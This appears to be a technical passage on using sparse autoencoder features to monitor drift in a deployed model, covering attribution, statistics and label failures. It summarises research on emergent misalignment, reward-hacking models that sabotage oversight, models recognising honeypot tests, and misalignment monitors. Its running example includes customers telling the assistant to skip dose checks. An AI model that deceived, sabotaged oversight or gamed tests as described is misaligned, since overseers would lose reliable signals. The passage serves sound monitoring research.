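Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that rankings based on observed activations and outputs cannot, in general, determine how a model would respond if a feature were changed. Ordinary inputs move the activation only in certain directions, so two models could agree on all of those inputs and still respond differently to a push in some other direction. No correlation or difference in averages computed from the inputs would tell the two models apart. Changing a single SAE feature by hand usually pushes the activation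 in one of these other directions.

For a model whose weights are available, gradients supply the missing information. Let $F$ be an output of interest, such as the log-probability of "approve", and let $\nabla F$ be its gradient with respect to the activation. To first order, a change $\Delta$ in the activation alters $F$ by $\Delta\cdot\nabla F$. For a mean shift, this gives each feature an estimated effect of $\Delta f_j\, d_j\cdot\nabla F$, with the gradient averaged over inputs. If the average gradient in the first worked example is $(0.1, 1)$, the picture changes completely:

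| Component | Share of the shift | Estimated effect on $F$ | Share of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 67% | 0.20 | 16% |
| Agreement | 30% | 0.86 | 68% |
| Reconstruction error | 3% | 0.20 | 16% |

The error has as much effect here as the feature that dominates the shift, so a small error share does not guarantee a small effect.

Guo and colleagues tested the gradient estimate on four combinations of model and SAE, from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. They set single features to zero and checked which way the output moved. When the output changed, the gradient had predicted the direction correctly in 91–97% of cases. A linear fit between feature strengths and outputs was right in only 17–35%, which is worse than guessing. This may be partly because the fit used only the last token and so predicted no change for features active elsewhere.

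In their illustration, Gemma 2 9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero hardly changes this probability. Setting the 23rd-ranked feature to zero alters the activation only a quarter as much but raises the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the answer. The researchers chose this example afterwards for its contrast, so the aggregate figures are better evidence. A gradient is a local estimate and can be wrong for large changes, so it makes sense to confirm the top few features by actually changing them.

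Agreement between several attribution methods does not replace that check. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained classifiers on SAE features from the smallest GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive. They attributed the classifiers' judgements to features with SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and with two gradient methods. They also increased each feature in the language model itself and measured the effect. On the nonlinear classifier, the methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42–0.80. Their correlations with the measured effect were 0.20–0.28 for its size and slightly below zero for its direction.

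Part of this gap comes from the study's design. The attributions explain a classifier that the researchers trained, while the interventions measure GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful", and the classifier and GPT-2 may rely on different features. But a drift monitor has the same mismatch, because it attributes a detector's score while the reviewer wants to know about the model. The study covers one small model and one task, so the exact correlations may not carry over to other settings.

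Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences themselves so they would know what had changed. When they added a clause that expressed a sentiment, the attribution methods identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.792. When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the AUROC was 0.520, about chance level.

For the wholesaler, the dangerous change could well be that the assistant stops comparing doses with the reference range. A feature for that comparison might be active on 30% of trusted replies, with an average activation of 0.30. Its absence from a single reply is weak evidence of a change, because most trusted replies lack it too. Over several hundred replies from the clinics, a fall in the average from 0.30 to 0.05 is clear, and it appears in the mean-shift formula as a negative $\Delta f_j$. A list of only the features that became more active would omit it.

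## What belongs in a feature-level drift report, and do such reports find real changes?

A feature-level drift report is a ranked list of the features whose use differs between two sets of inputs, with the size of each change, its uncertainty and a few example inputs. The size can be the change in the percentage of messages on which a feature is active. This is simpler than the attribution shares from the previous section, and unlike those shares, reviewers can check it by reading the messages.

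### Building the list

The wholesaler first chooses a reference window of trusted messages and a current window of new ones. Suppose the reference window holds 4,000 of last year's checked messages and the current window holds 400 messages from the clinics. A feature active on 81% of clinic messages and 2% of all others would then rise from 2% to 81%. If the current window covered a whole week's traffic and the clinics sent a tenth of it, the same feature would rise only to 9.9%. A narrow window makes the change easier to see, but it holds fewer messages, and somebody has to know whose messages to put in it. The wholesaler must also run both windows through the same model version, prompt template and SAE, or the list will mix changes from several causes.

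A common rule is to count a feature as firing on a message if it is active on at least one token, which makes long messages more likely to count. A feature that fires by chance on one token in a thousand will fire somewhere in 9.5% of 100-token messages and 25.9% of 300-token messages. If vets write longer messages than pharmacists, nearly every feature will seem to have become more common, so it helps to compare messages of similar length.

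Part of the wholesaler's report might look like this:

| Feature label | Trusted messages | Clinic messages | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterinary medicine | 2% | 81% | +79 | +75 to +83 |
| Children's doses | 15% | 1% | −14 | −15.5 to −12.5 |
| Agreement with the customer | 12% | 19% | +7 | +3 to +11 |
| Polite closing | 40% | 43% | +3 | −2 to +8 |

The intervals extend 1.96 standard errors to either side. For rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in windows of $n_1$ and $n_2$ messages, the standard error of the difference is

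$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

Ranking by percentage points puts common features first. Suppose a feature for hidden instructions fires on 4 of the trusted messages and 8 of the clinic messages. Its rate rises only 1.9 points, from 0.1% to 2%, so it ranks below polite closings. But the chance of at least 8 of those 12 messages landing in the much smaller clinic window would be about 1.6 in a million if the windows did not differ. That is stronger evidence of a change than the report has for the agreement feature. Ranking by strength of evidence can put trivial changes near the top, because with enough messages the evidence for even a trivial change becomes strong. It seems best to print both columns and let the reviewer sort by either.

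Counts also ignore how strongly a feature fires. A feature might fire at strength 1 on every trusted message, but at 0.5 on half of the new messages and 1.5 on the other half. Its firing rate and average strength would be the same on both sets. *LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026), a method for comparing sets of images, instead compares each feature's whole distribution of strengths. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and largest for distributions that don't overlap, like the two in this example.

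The example inputs should come from both windows. For the agreement feature, the reviewer needs trusted and clinic messages on which it fires, including some picked at random and not just the strongest. The reviewer also needs a few messages on which it doesn't fire. If the feature fires on "yes, that dose is fine" in one window and on "good boy" in the other, the two percentages measure different things.

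The report should also include the share of the shift that falls into the reconstruction error and is therefore unexplained. Calculating this share requires the activations, not just the counts. Without this figure, a reviewer can't tell whether the listed features account for 90% of the shift or 20%.

### 65,536 tests at once

If a drift report flags every feature whose 95% interval for the change excludes zero, it will flag about 3,277 of 65,536 features even when none has changed. Some of those features will have labels that sound alarming.

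The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Here $0.05/65{,}536$ is about $7.6\times10^{-7}$, so a change has to reach nearly 5 standard errors and not just 2. The chance of even one false entry in the whole list is then at most 5%, however the features depend on one another. Unfortunately, the correction also removes the entry that matters most to the wholesaler. The usual test for two proportions puts the agreement feature's rise at about 4.0 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.000058. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true rates were equal.)

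False-discovery control tolerates some false entries as long as they make up a small share of the list on average. The best-known version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{m}$$

where $q$ is the tolerated share. It then keeps the first $k$ features. With $q = 0.1$, the agreement feature stays in if at least 39 features, itself included, have p-values as small as its own. A new topic can easily shift that many, since dogs, cats, breeds and body weights may each have their own feature. The large benign shift therefore loosens the test for everything else. It also makes the list longer, and a list of 300 entries may contain about 30 false ones. The usual proof assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way, which SAE features need not be.

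An easier remedy is to choose a few features before looking at the data. If the wholesaler keeps a watch list of 20 safety-related features and tests those separately, the Bonferroni threshold rises to 0.0025, and the agreement feature passes easily.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied another kind of false-discovery control, called knockoffs. A knockoff is a synthetic decoy for a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but it adds no information about the outcome. Enkhbayar fitted one classifier to the features and their decoys together, then subtracted the size of each decoy's weight from the size of its original's weight to get a score $W_j$. If a feature has no link of its own to the outcome, it and its decoy are interchangeable, and $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative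 scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are flukes. The procedure keeps features with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\max\big(1,\ \#\{j : W_j \ge t\}\big)} \le q$$

Enkhbayar's experiment used Pythia-70M, a tiny model by current standards, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The outcome was whether a sentence was positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, out of the SAE's 32,768, and the procedure selected 129 of them at $q = 0.1$.

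Failing the test does not show that a feature carries no signal, though Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The 10% limit holds on average over repeated experiments, so this particular list of 129 could exceed it. The limit also requires decoys that match the joint distribution of the real features. Enkhbayar drew the decoys from a Gaussian distribution, which is a doubtful match for feature strengths that are often exactly zero.

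To apply knockoffs to drift, one would use the window each message came from as the outcome. This would thin out near-duplicates, because the procedure keeps a feature only if it adds information that the other features don't provide. But it can also hide real changes from the people doing triage. The veterinary features alone may identify almost every clinic message. The agreement feature then adds no information about the window, so the procedure may drop it even though the assistant does agree more often. The initial step, which keeps only the most active features, would probably have removed the hidden-instruction feature too.

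The intervals in the table treat the 400 clinic messages as independent, but they come from 40 clinics, and one clinic that sends many messages may account for much of the agreement. P-values that assume independence are wrong for the same reason, and correcting for multiple tests does not fix them. With ten messages per clinic and a correlation of 0.2 between messages from the same clinic, the variance of the clinic rate is $1 + 9\times0.2 = 2.8$ times as large. The interval for agreement then widens from +3 to +11 to roughly +0.5 to +13.5. Resampling whole clinics instead of single messages accounts for the correlation without requiring a guess at its size.

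### Recovering differences that are already known

The most direct test of a drift report is to compare two sets whose difference the experimenter already knows. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for text in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They passed each document through a "reader" model, the open language model Llama 3.3 70B, and extracted its layer 50 features with a ready-made SAE from Goodfire, an interpretability company. For each of the 65,536 features, they took the maximum activation over the document's tokens and used it to mark the feature as active or inactive. They then subtracted the share of documents with that feature active in one set from the share in the other.

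In one test the sets were film descriptions of different genres, and in another they were one model's answers to the same questions in different tones. A second language model, GPT-5, compared the top five features with the known difference and scored 1 for the same, 0.5 for related and 0 for unrelated. The averages were 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Because related features earn half a point, these averages are not the share of differences the method found. For a shift to an "organized" tone, one top feature had the label "Q/A transition points in educational content", which a reviewer might well not connect with that tone.

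For comparisons with no known answer, Jiang and colleagues added two steps. They relabelled the 200 features with the largest differences, because the existing labels were not always reliable, and had a language model condense them into at most ten hypotheses. Another model then checked every response for each hypothesised property. On 1,000 chat prompts, xAI's Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other frontier models, and invited further interaction 46 points more often. The wholesaler can easily copy the checking step by having someone count how many replies in each window accept a dose that the customer proposed. Using fresh replies for the count would make the test stricter than that of Jiang and colleagues, who checked their hypotheses on the same responses they had used to generate them.

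For comparison, Jiang and colleagues had language models read pairs of responses and describe the differences directly. This used 2 to 8 times as many tokens as the SAE method, even counting the tokens the SAE method used for relabelling, and the differences the language models proposed were smaller on average when checked. The SAE method saves the most tokens when comparing many models, because it computes each response's features only once. Jiang and colleagues built these baselines themselves, so a better-tuned one might narrow the gap.

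The same toolkit addresses the previous section's case, where two features start firing together while their separate rates stay the same. Jiang and colleagues computed how often each pair of features occurs together within a dataset. They kept pairs that occur together far more often than chance but have labels with unrelated meanings, which removes pairs such as "dog" and "pet". When they hid ten texts with an odd combination, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones, the method recovered the combination. A language model that read the same texts in ten shuffled orders found the combination in only some of those orders.

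Jiang and colleagues ran the method on a sample of the training data for Tulu 3, an open model, and found a link between certain mathematics prompts and the word "hope" in the responses. They traced the link to the phrase "I hope it is correct". Testing Tulu 3 on new prompts confirmed that it had learned to add the phrase, even to some coding answers. They searched for such links within one dataset and did not test whether any had become more common between two windows, but the wholesaler could run the same search on each window and compare the results.

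Real shifts may affect only a small part of a window. To simulate this with photographs, Flora and colleagues built pairs of image sets that mostly matched. For example, both sets showed dogs in various settings, but roughly 5% of the pictures included surfboards in one set and motorcycles in the other. They scored each predicted difference by its similarity in meaning to the correct word. SAE features averaged 0.548 over 90 pairs, against 0.298 for an earlier method that captions images and has a language model compare the captions. The SAE's scores hardly fell as the differing pictures became rarer. These scores can be used to rank the two methods, but they can't be converted into a rate of correct answers.

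Flora and colleagues also point out that an SAE can miss a difference that its dictionary has no feature for. They therefore train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart, then caption the few images it assigns to one set with the highest confidence. When features leave a large share of the shift unexplained, a reviewer could do much the same with text by reading the ten clinic messages that such a classifier scores as least like the trusted ones.

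### A reader model sees only the text

Jiang and colleagues could study Grok-4 because their method needs only its responses. Relying only on responses is a serious limitation for monitoring, because the reader's features then depend on the text alone. If two versions of the wholesaler's assistant give the same reply for different reasons, the reader's two reports will be identical. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant for exactly this case.

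A reader model can still be useful alongside an SAE on the monitored model's own activations. If both reports show an increase in agreement, the change is visible in the replies and a person can confirm it by reading them. If only the internal report shows it, the reviewer has a reason to look for a change that isn't visible in the replies, although the reader model's dictionary may lack the feature.

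A dictionary may also be missing the features that would be most useful for finding harmful changes. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features in their SAE, and they suggest this may be because Goodfire had removed "a significant portion of harmful features".

### The same prompts, before and after training

When the model has changed, the two windows can contain the same prompts, so a new topic can't explain the difference. The comparison needs one SAE that works on both versions. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether SAEs can do this, using six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The researchers trained SAEs on the base models, which only continue text, and applied them to the chat versions, which are trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The unexplained part of the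 variance rose by about 5% when the text changed from web documents to chats, and by another 2–3% when the model changed too.

They propose that further training mostly changes when existing features fire and creates few new ones. On the 13–17% of tokens where base and chat activations differed most, the active features of the two versions overlapped by 10–50%. Some of the mismatch may come from features close to their firing threshold, as with Chopra's comparison of feature lists.

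The better evidence concerns refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Galichin and colleagues computed a refusal direction, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. They ranked the SAE features by how much more strongly each fired on harmful requests, once in the chat model and once in the base model. They then rebuilt the refusal direction from the top 64 features in each ranking, and only 5 features were in both sets.

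| | Features ranked in the chat model | Features ranked in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the rebuilt direction | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding it | about 50% | under 5% |

Before any removal, the chat model responded safely to all of the harmful requests. So features that the base model already had, but used differently, control much of the chat model's refusal. A cosine similarity of 0.51 means the 64 features capture only about a quarter of the direction's squared length. A report can therefore be useful even when it leaves a large share unexplained, because an incomplete list of features can be enough to control a behaviour.

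Two things complicate the comparison with the base model. Galichin and colleagues were rebuilding the chat model's refusal direction, so features chosen from the chat model's activations had an advantage. The two models also received the requests in different formats, because base models have no chat template, and some features may have responded to the format.

### Which changed feature explains the behaviour?

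Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for its cause inside the company's GPT-4o model. They trained copies of the model on incorrect advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

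The researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after training, ranked features by the increase in average activation, and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original model with each of these features by adding its direction to the activation at every token, and measured how often the model gave misaligned answers. Ten features stood out, and subtracting them from the misaligned models reduced the misalignment.

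The most effective of the ten features fires on speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. It ranked only tenth by size of increase. The other nine, many of them related to sarcasm, ranked 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. A reviewer would have seen one of the ten in the first ten lines of this report and four in the first hundred. Ranking by size of change narrowed 2.1 million features to a workable number, but finding the important ones among them required interventions.

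The increase in the toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. The feature was also clearly more active in models trained on 5% bad data, even though their misalignment score was 0%. The score first rose above zero at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. These are separate models trained on different mixtures, so the result doesn't show that the feature gives earlier warning during a single training run.

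A reviewer looking at the 5% model could not tell whether the report had found a hidden problem or raised a false alarm. Another OpenAI experiment makes a hidden problem seem more likely. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature had become more active, and it showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight on other tests.

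Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy. They already knew what the bad behaviour was and had prompts that brought it out, the extra training was short, and the misalignment was probably one of the biggest changes in the model. When they repeated the ranking using only the training examples, not the test prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. But someone would have had to pick those four out of the 100 without a known behaviour to test against.

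Training on bad medical advice makes medical features more active, just as the clinics make animal features more active. A follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), uses a contrast that cancels out changes caused only by the subject of the training data. It takes the 200 features with the largest increase and the 200 with the largest decrease in each subject area. The researchers then choose among these by hand, prioritizing features that recur across subjects or have labels about things like jailbreaks, deception or refusal. The result therefore depends on the labels being right, and a feature with a dull label may never be examined further.

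The wholesaler could use the same contrast in a second report, comparing clinic messages where the assistant accepted a wrong dose with those where it corrected one. Both groups are about animals, so the veterinary features should largely drop out of the list, leaving more room for features that distinguish the two kinds of reply.

### Seven named directions against an SAE

A monitor that uses directions chosen in advance may again do better than a list of features when the behaviour is already known. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions that express it and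 five that contradict it, and combined them with 30 questions. The trait's direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of instructions.

During training they saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every ten steps. They ran 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint and measured how far the average activation had moved along each of the seven directions. A regression model, fitted on earlier training runs, turned the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The researchers called a checkpoint dangerous if its actual rate exceeded 6%. On 468 checkpoints from datasets that the regression had not seen, 217 of them dangerous, the results were:

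| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Length of the activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Seven directions of greatest variance in the shifts | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |

Seven directions for unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9%, so the choice of traits matters, not just their number. The SAE result is weaker evidence about SAEs in general, because Nghiem and colleagues trained theirs from scratch with 256 features, compared with 65,536 in the work of Galichin and colleagues and 2.1 million at OpenAI. A dictionary of 256 features is probably too small to include one as specific as a toxic persona. Nobody has yet run this comparison with a large SAE.

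Their control experiment bears more directly on triage. They took a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports, had GPT-4o write a harmless answer to each question, and trained each model separately on the two versions. The harmless training also shifted the activations a long way. In Llama, the shift was 72% as large as the one from the dangerous training, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitor flagged 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones. So the pattern across the seven directions could distinguish a large benign shift from a dangerous one, which the size of the shift could not do reliably.

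That success depended on calibration with known dangerous examples. When Nghiem and colleagues removed both the datasets of harmful advice and the extreme-sports data from the calibration set, the monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. On a larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the version in the table missed all of them until the researchers recalibrated it on that model's own training runs, after which it missed 16.4%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began. For most runs that became dangerous, the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the bad behaviour, so the monitor is mainly useful for avoiding the need to test every checkpoint.

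The seven numbers help predict misalignment but don't explain it. Nghiem and colleagues warn against treating the directions as separate probes, and the traits that mattered most differed from model to model. A fall along "harmlessness" therefore doesn't prove that the model has become less harmless.

### A feature comparison before a model's release

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic compared the model's features across training. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an SAE trained on a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. After checking that the SAE worked about equally well on other snapshots, the researchers compared an early snapshot with the final model. For each of several sets of prompts, they listed the ten features whose average activation had risen most.

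Some sets consisted of "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. On one of them, the feature that rose most was "fake or suspicious content". Features for machine-generated text and for fictional content also reached the top ten on at least one such set. Hardly anything changed on ordinary documents, while a lot changed on ordinary chat questions, mostly in features for conversation formatting. These controls make it less likely that the model had simply started treating all text as fake. Even so, the honeypot lists contained entries such as word fragments and JavaScript syntax, and people had rewritten the labels of all the features that the researchers singled out.

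The final model misbehaved less on such tests than earlier snapshots did, which could mean that it was better aligned or that it had become better at recognising tests. To check whether recognition mattered, Anthropic suppressed these features and other directions related to tests and fiction. The model normally took no misaligned action on any of 100 honeypot prompts. Suppressing some of the directions raised the rate of misaligned actions to 8–9% at most, while suppressing ten random features left it at zero. The feature list led the researchers to a cause they could not have found from the test scores alone, though they also had another clue, because the model had begun to say more often that it was being tested.

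Anthropic has continued to use SAE features in this way. Its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, lists them among the practical tools for investigating model behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's work on the later Claude Mythos Preview, describes using gradients to find the features that affect the output, which is similar to the check in the previous section.

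The Sonnet 4.5 features were much less useful for judging single responses. Anthropic tested on 1,000 responses from the early snapshot whether the features could separate misaligned responses from aligned ones in which the model had not mentioned being tested. The features performed better than chance, but only weakly. A feature can therefore help explain why two versions of a model behave differently and still be a poor guide to which individual responses a reviewer should escalate.

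## When does a feature label mislead the reviewer?

People rewrote the key labels in the Sonnet 4.5 comparison, but the wholesaler's reviewer will usually see a language model's unedited label. If that label is wrong, the reviewer can reach the wrong verdict even when the change in the feature is measured perfectly.

### From examples to a label, and from the label to a score

A language model, called the explainer, writes each label after reading a set of passages. If it is given only the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, the label may describe a special case of what the feature responds to. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, gave their explainer up to 15 such passages. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, ranked passages by activation strength and gave one of their explainers five from each quarter, so that the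 set included weak activations.

A second language model, the scorer, then tests the label. In a detection test, it reads a mix of passages that do and don't activate the feature, and uses the label to guess which ones do. In a fuzzing test, some tokens are marked, and the scorer guesses whether they are the tokens where the feature fires or random ones. An embedding test uses no scorer. It converts the label and the passages into vectors and measures, as an AUROC, how reliably the activating passages lie closer to the label than the others do. Chance is 0.5 on all three tests. A high detection score with a low fuzzing score suggests that the label matches the general subject but not the words that trigger the feature.

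These scores are weak evidence, partly because they depend on which model explains the features and which one scores the explanations. Delisle and Tan had two language models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B, swap these roles. For the most important features of an SAE on Pythia-1.4B, the mean AUROC was 0.551 when Qwen explained and Mistral scored, and 0.669 with the roles reversed. After the researchers removed the dominant direction from the activations, the two figures rose to 0.732 and 0.743, so the choice of scorer may matter most for features that are hard to describe.

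Two language models can also misinterpret a feature in the same way, in which case the scorer will accept the explainer's incorrect label. Kim and colleagues used the same Llama model as scorer and as one of three explainers. They argue that a classification task gives a model little opportunity to favour its own writing, but they did not measure the bias. Language models can also write deliberately deceptive labels.

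### A label that scores 93% and is still wrong

Suppose the wholesaler generates its labels from last year's messages, and one feature fires on any imperative sentence. In pharmacists' messages, most of these sentences are about medicines, such as "take one tablet with food" or "avoid alcohol". The explainer reads twenty of these sentences and labels the feature "medical advice".

The detection test uses 50 messages that activate the feature and 50 random messages that don't, the same numbers as in Korznikov and colleagues' test. Of the activating messages, 46 contain medical advice and 4 contain other orders, such as "cancel the second box". Of the non-activating messages, 3 give medical advice without an imperative, such as "the usual dose is 5 mg". A scorer that applies the label perfectly gets $46 + 47 = 93$ of the 100 right.

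Harder passages would reveal the mistake. If the test used 50 commands unrelated to medicine and 50 pieces of medical advice phrased as statements, the same scorer would get all 100 wrong.

In the clinics' messages, the feature's firing rate rises from 20% to 34%, so it fires on 56 more of the 400 messages than it would have at last year's rate. Most of the extra messages are orders for pet food, but in six a clinic tells the assistant to skip the reference table and confirm the dose as given. The drift report lists the change as "medical advice, +14 points". The reviewer thinks this is normal for new customers of a medicines wholesaler and accepts the shift. The label "instructions to do something" would have given the reviewer a reason to read the extra messages.

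The same label can also cause a false alarm. If the rules forbid the assistant from giving medical advice and the feature fires on its replies, a reply such as "please call us before noon" will count towards an apparent breach even though it gives no medical advice.

### Wrong label or wrong feature?

A label is too narrow if the feature also fires on text that the label doesn't cover. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found several examples in SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. A layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" fires on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". Another feature, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", also fires on a photographer's "perfect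 exposure".

A label is too broad if it covers text on which the feature doesn't fire. In layer 18 of the same model, a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" works well in English, German and Japanese, but it doesn't fire on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema". Two features with nearly the same label therefore respond to different things, and a reviewer who sees both in a report couldn't tell that from the labels. The "medical advice" label is both too narrow and too broad, because the feature also fires on orders for pet food but doesn't fire on advice phrased as a statement.

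A better label would fix these cases, but it would not help when a feature fires on passages that have nothing in common. The explainer will probably describe a pattern anyway, so the reviewer should treat such a feature as unlabeled, however plausible the description sounds.

The features can also divide a concept in an arbitrary place. One of the experts who tested Kim and colleagues' system compared two features of Gemma 2 9B. One seemed to fire on every word beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", except "state", and the other fired only on "state". Each feature's label fitted its own examples, so the expert could see the problem only by reading the two side by side.

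Splitting a concept arbitrarily between two features can reverse the apparent direction of a change. Suppose one feature fires on replies that agree with the customer without using the word "fine", and a second fires on replies that agree and do use it. The first fires on 10% of replies to trusted messages and 8% of replies to clinic messages, and the second fires on 2% and 11%. Agreement has risen from 12% to 19%, but the report lists "agreement with the customer, −2" and "the word 'fine', +9".

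Larger dictionaries may repair some splits. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose that a growing SAE recovers real concepts in order of how common they are, if the number of active features suits the data. If so, a broad feature that splits as the dictionary grows should return in a still larger one. They trained SAEs of up to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE, and some broad features did disappear and come back. They tested no chat models, so it's an open question whether a larger dictionary would help the wholesaler.

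### Features that stay silent

When a feature doesn't fire on a text that fits its label, either the label is too broad or the feature is unreliable. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without using labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages on which it fires. In early trials, when they added an automatically generated label to the prompt, the new passages were less likely to activate the feature. They suspect that some labels were too general or imprecise.

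Tian and colleagues applied this test to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 2,061 features they could test were sensitive, but some with good label scores were not. Of the 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth.

Some generated passages may have failed to activate a feature because they didn't capture what its examples have in common. To check this, the researchers had human annotators, including members of the team, compare 102 passages with a feature's examples without knowing where each passage came from. The annotators rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from its examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it. They rated only one of the 62 failed passages "unrelated". The check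 covered only features with high label scores, where a failure to activate is most surprising.

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million. Smaller SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, showed the same trend. One known cause is feature absorption, where a narrow feature such as "algebra" fires in place of a broader one such as "mathematics". Training rewards this because it keeps the number of active features low.

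The comparison across SAE sizes is imperfect because Tian and colleagues had to leave out features that were too rare or that stopped firing when they shortened the examples. This removed 51% of the features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% in the million-feature SAEs. A feature for hidden instructions could easily be among the rare ones, so its sensitivity would remain unknown.

For a drift report, uneven sensitivity is worse than low sensitivity. Suppose the agreement feature fires on 90% of the replies that agree with a pharmacist but on only 40% of those that agree with a vet. If the assistant agrees in a fifth of its replies to each group, the report shows 18% for pharmacists and 8% for vets. If the assistant then agrees with vets twice as often, the report shows 16%, which still looks like less agreement than with pharmacists. (Labels and features may fit new kinds of input less well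 in general, which the next section takes up.)

### Three experts and 16,384 features

Nobody has a set of correct labels for SAE features, so it is hard to know how often labels fail. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, an interactive program for sorting features by the kinds of failure described above, and tried it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B.

An expert first compares pairs of features with similar directions to check whether the split between them is arbitrary. For each remaining feature, the expert checks whether labels from three explainers fit the examples. If the labels don't fit, the expert decides whether the explainers missed a surface pattern (such as shared letters), missed a topic or tone, or had no pattern to find. At each stage, a classifier trained on the expert's decisions sorts the rest. The program selects typical cases for the expert first,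 then those hardest for the classifier to sort, and finally those that other classifiers sort differently.

Three researchers with one to three years of experience in the area took part. They made 138, 167 and 168 decisions by hand, in 127, 112 and 132 minutes. After the classifiers had sorted the rest, the totals were:

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
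| No coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Label misses a surface pattern | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Label misses a topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Arbitrary split | 57 | 18 | 42 |

In their sessions, the experts classified 45–51% of the features as "well explained", and most of the failures were in the features rather than the labels. If that is right, better prompts for the explainer would fix only a small part of the problem.

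The totals are rough, though, because each expert gave a final category by hand to only about a hundred features. The close agreement on the first row is also less impressive than it looks, since all three experts started from the same default cut-off on label scores, which Kim and colleagues had set to roughly balance adequate and inadequate labels.

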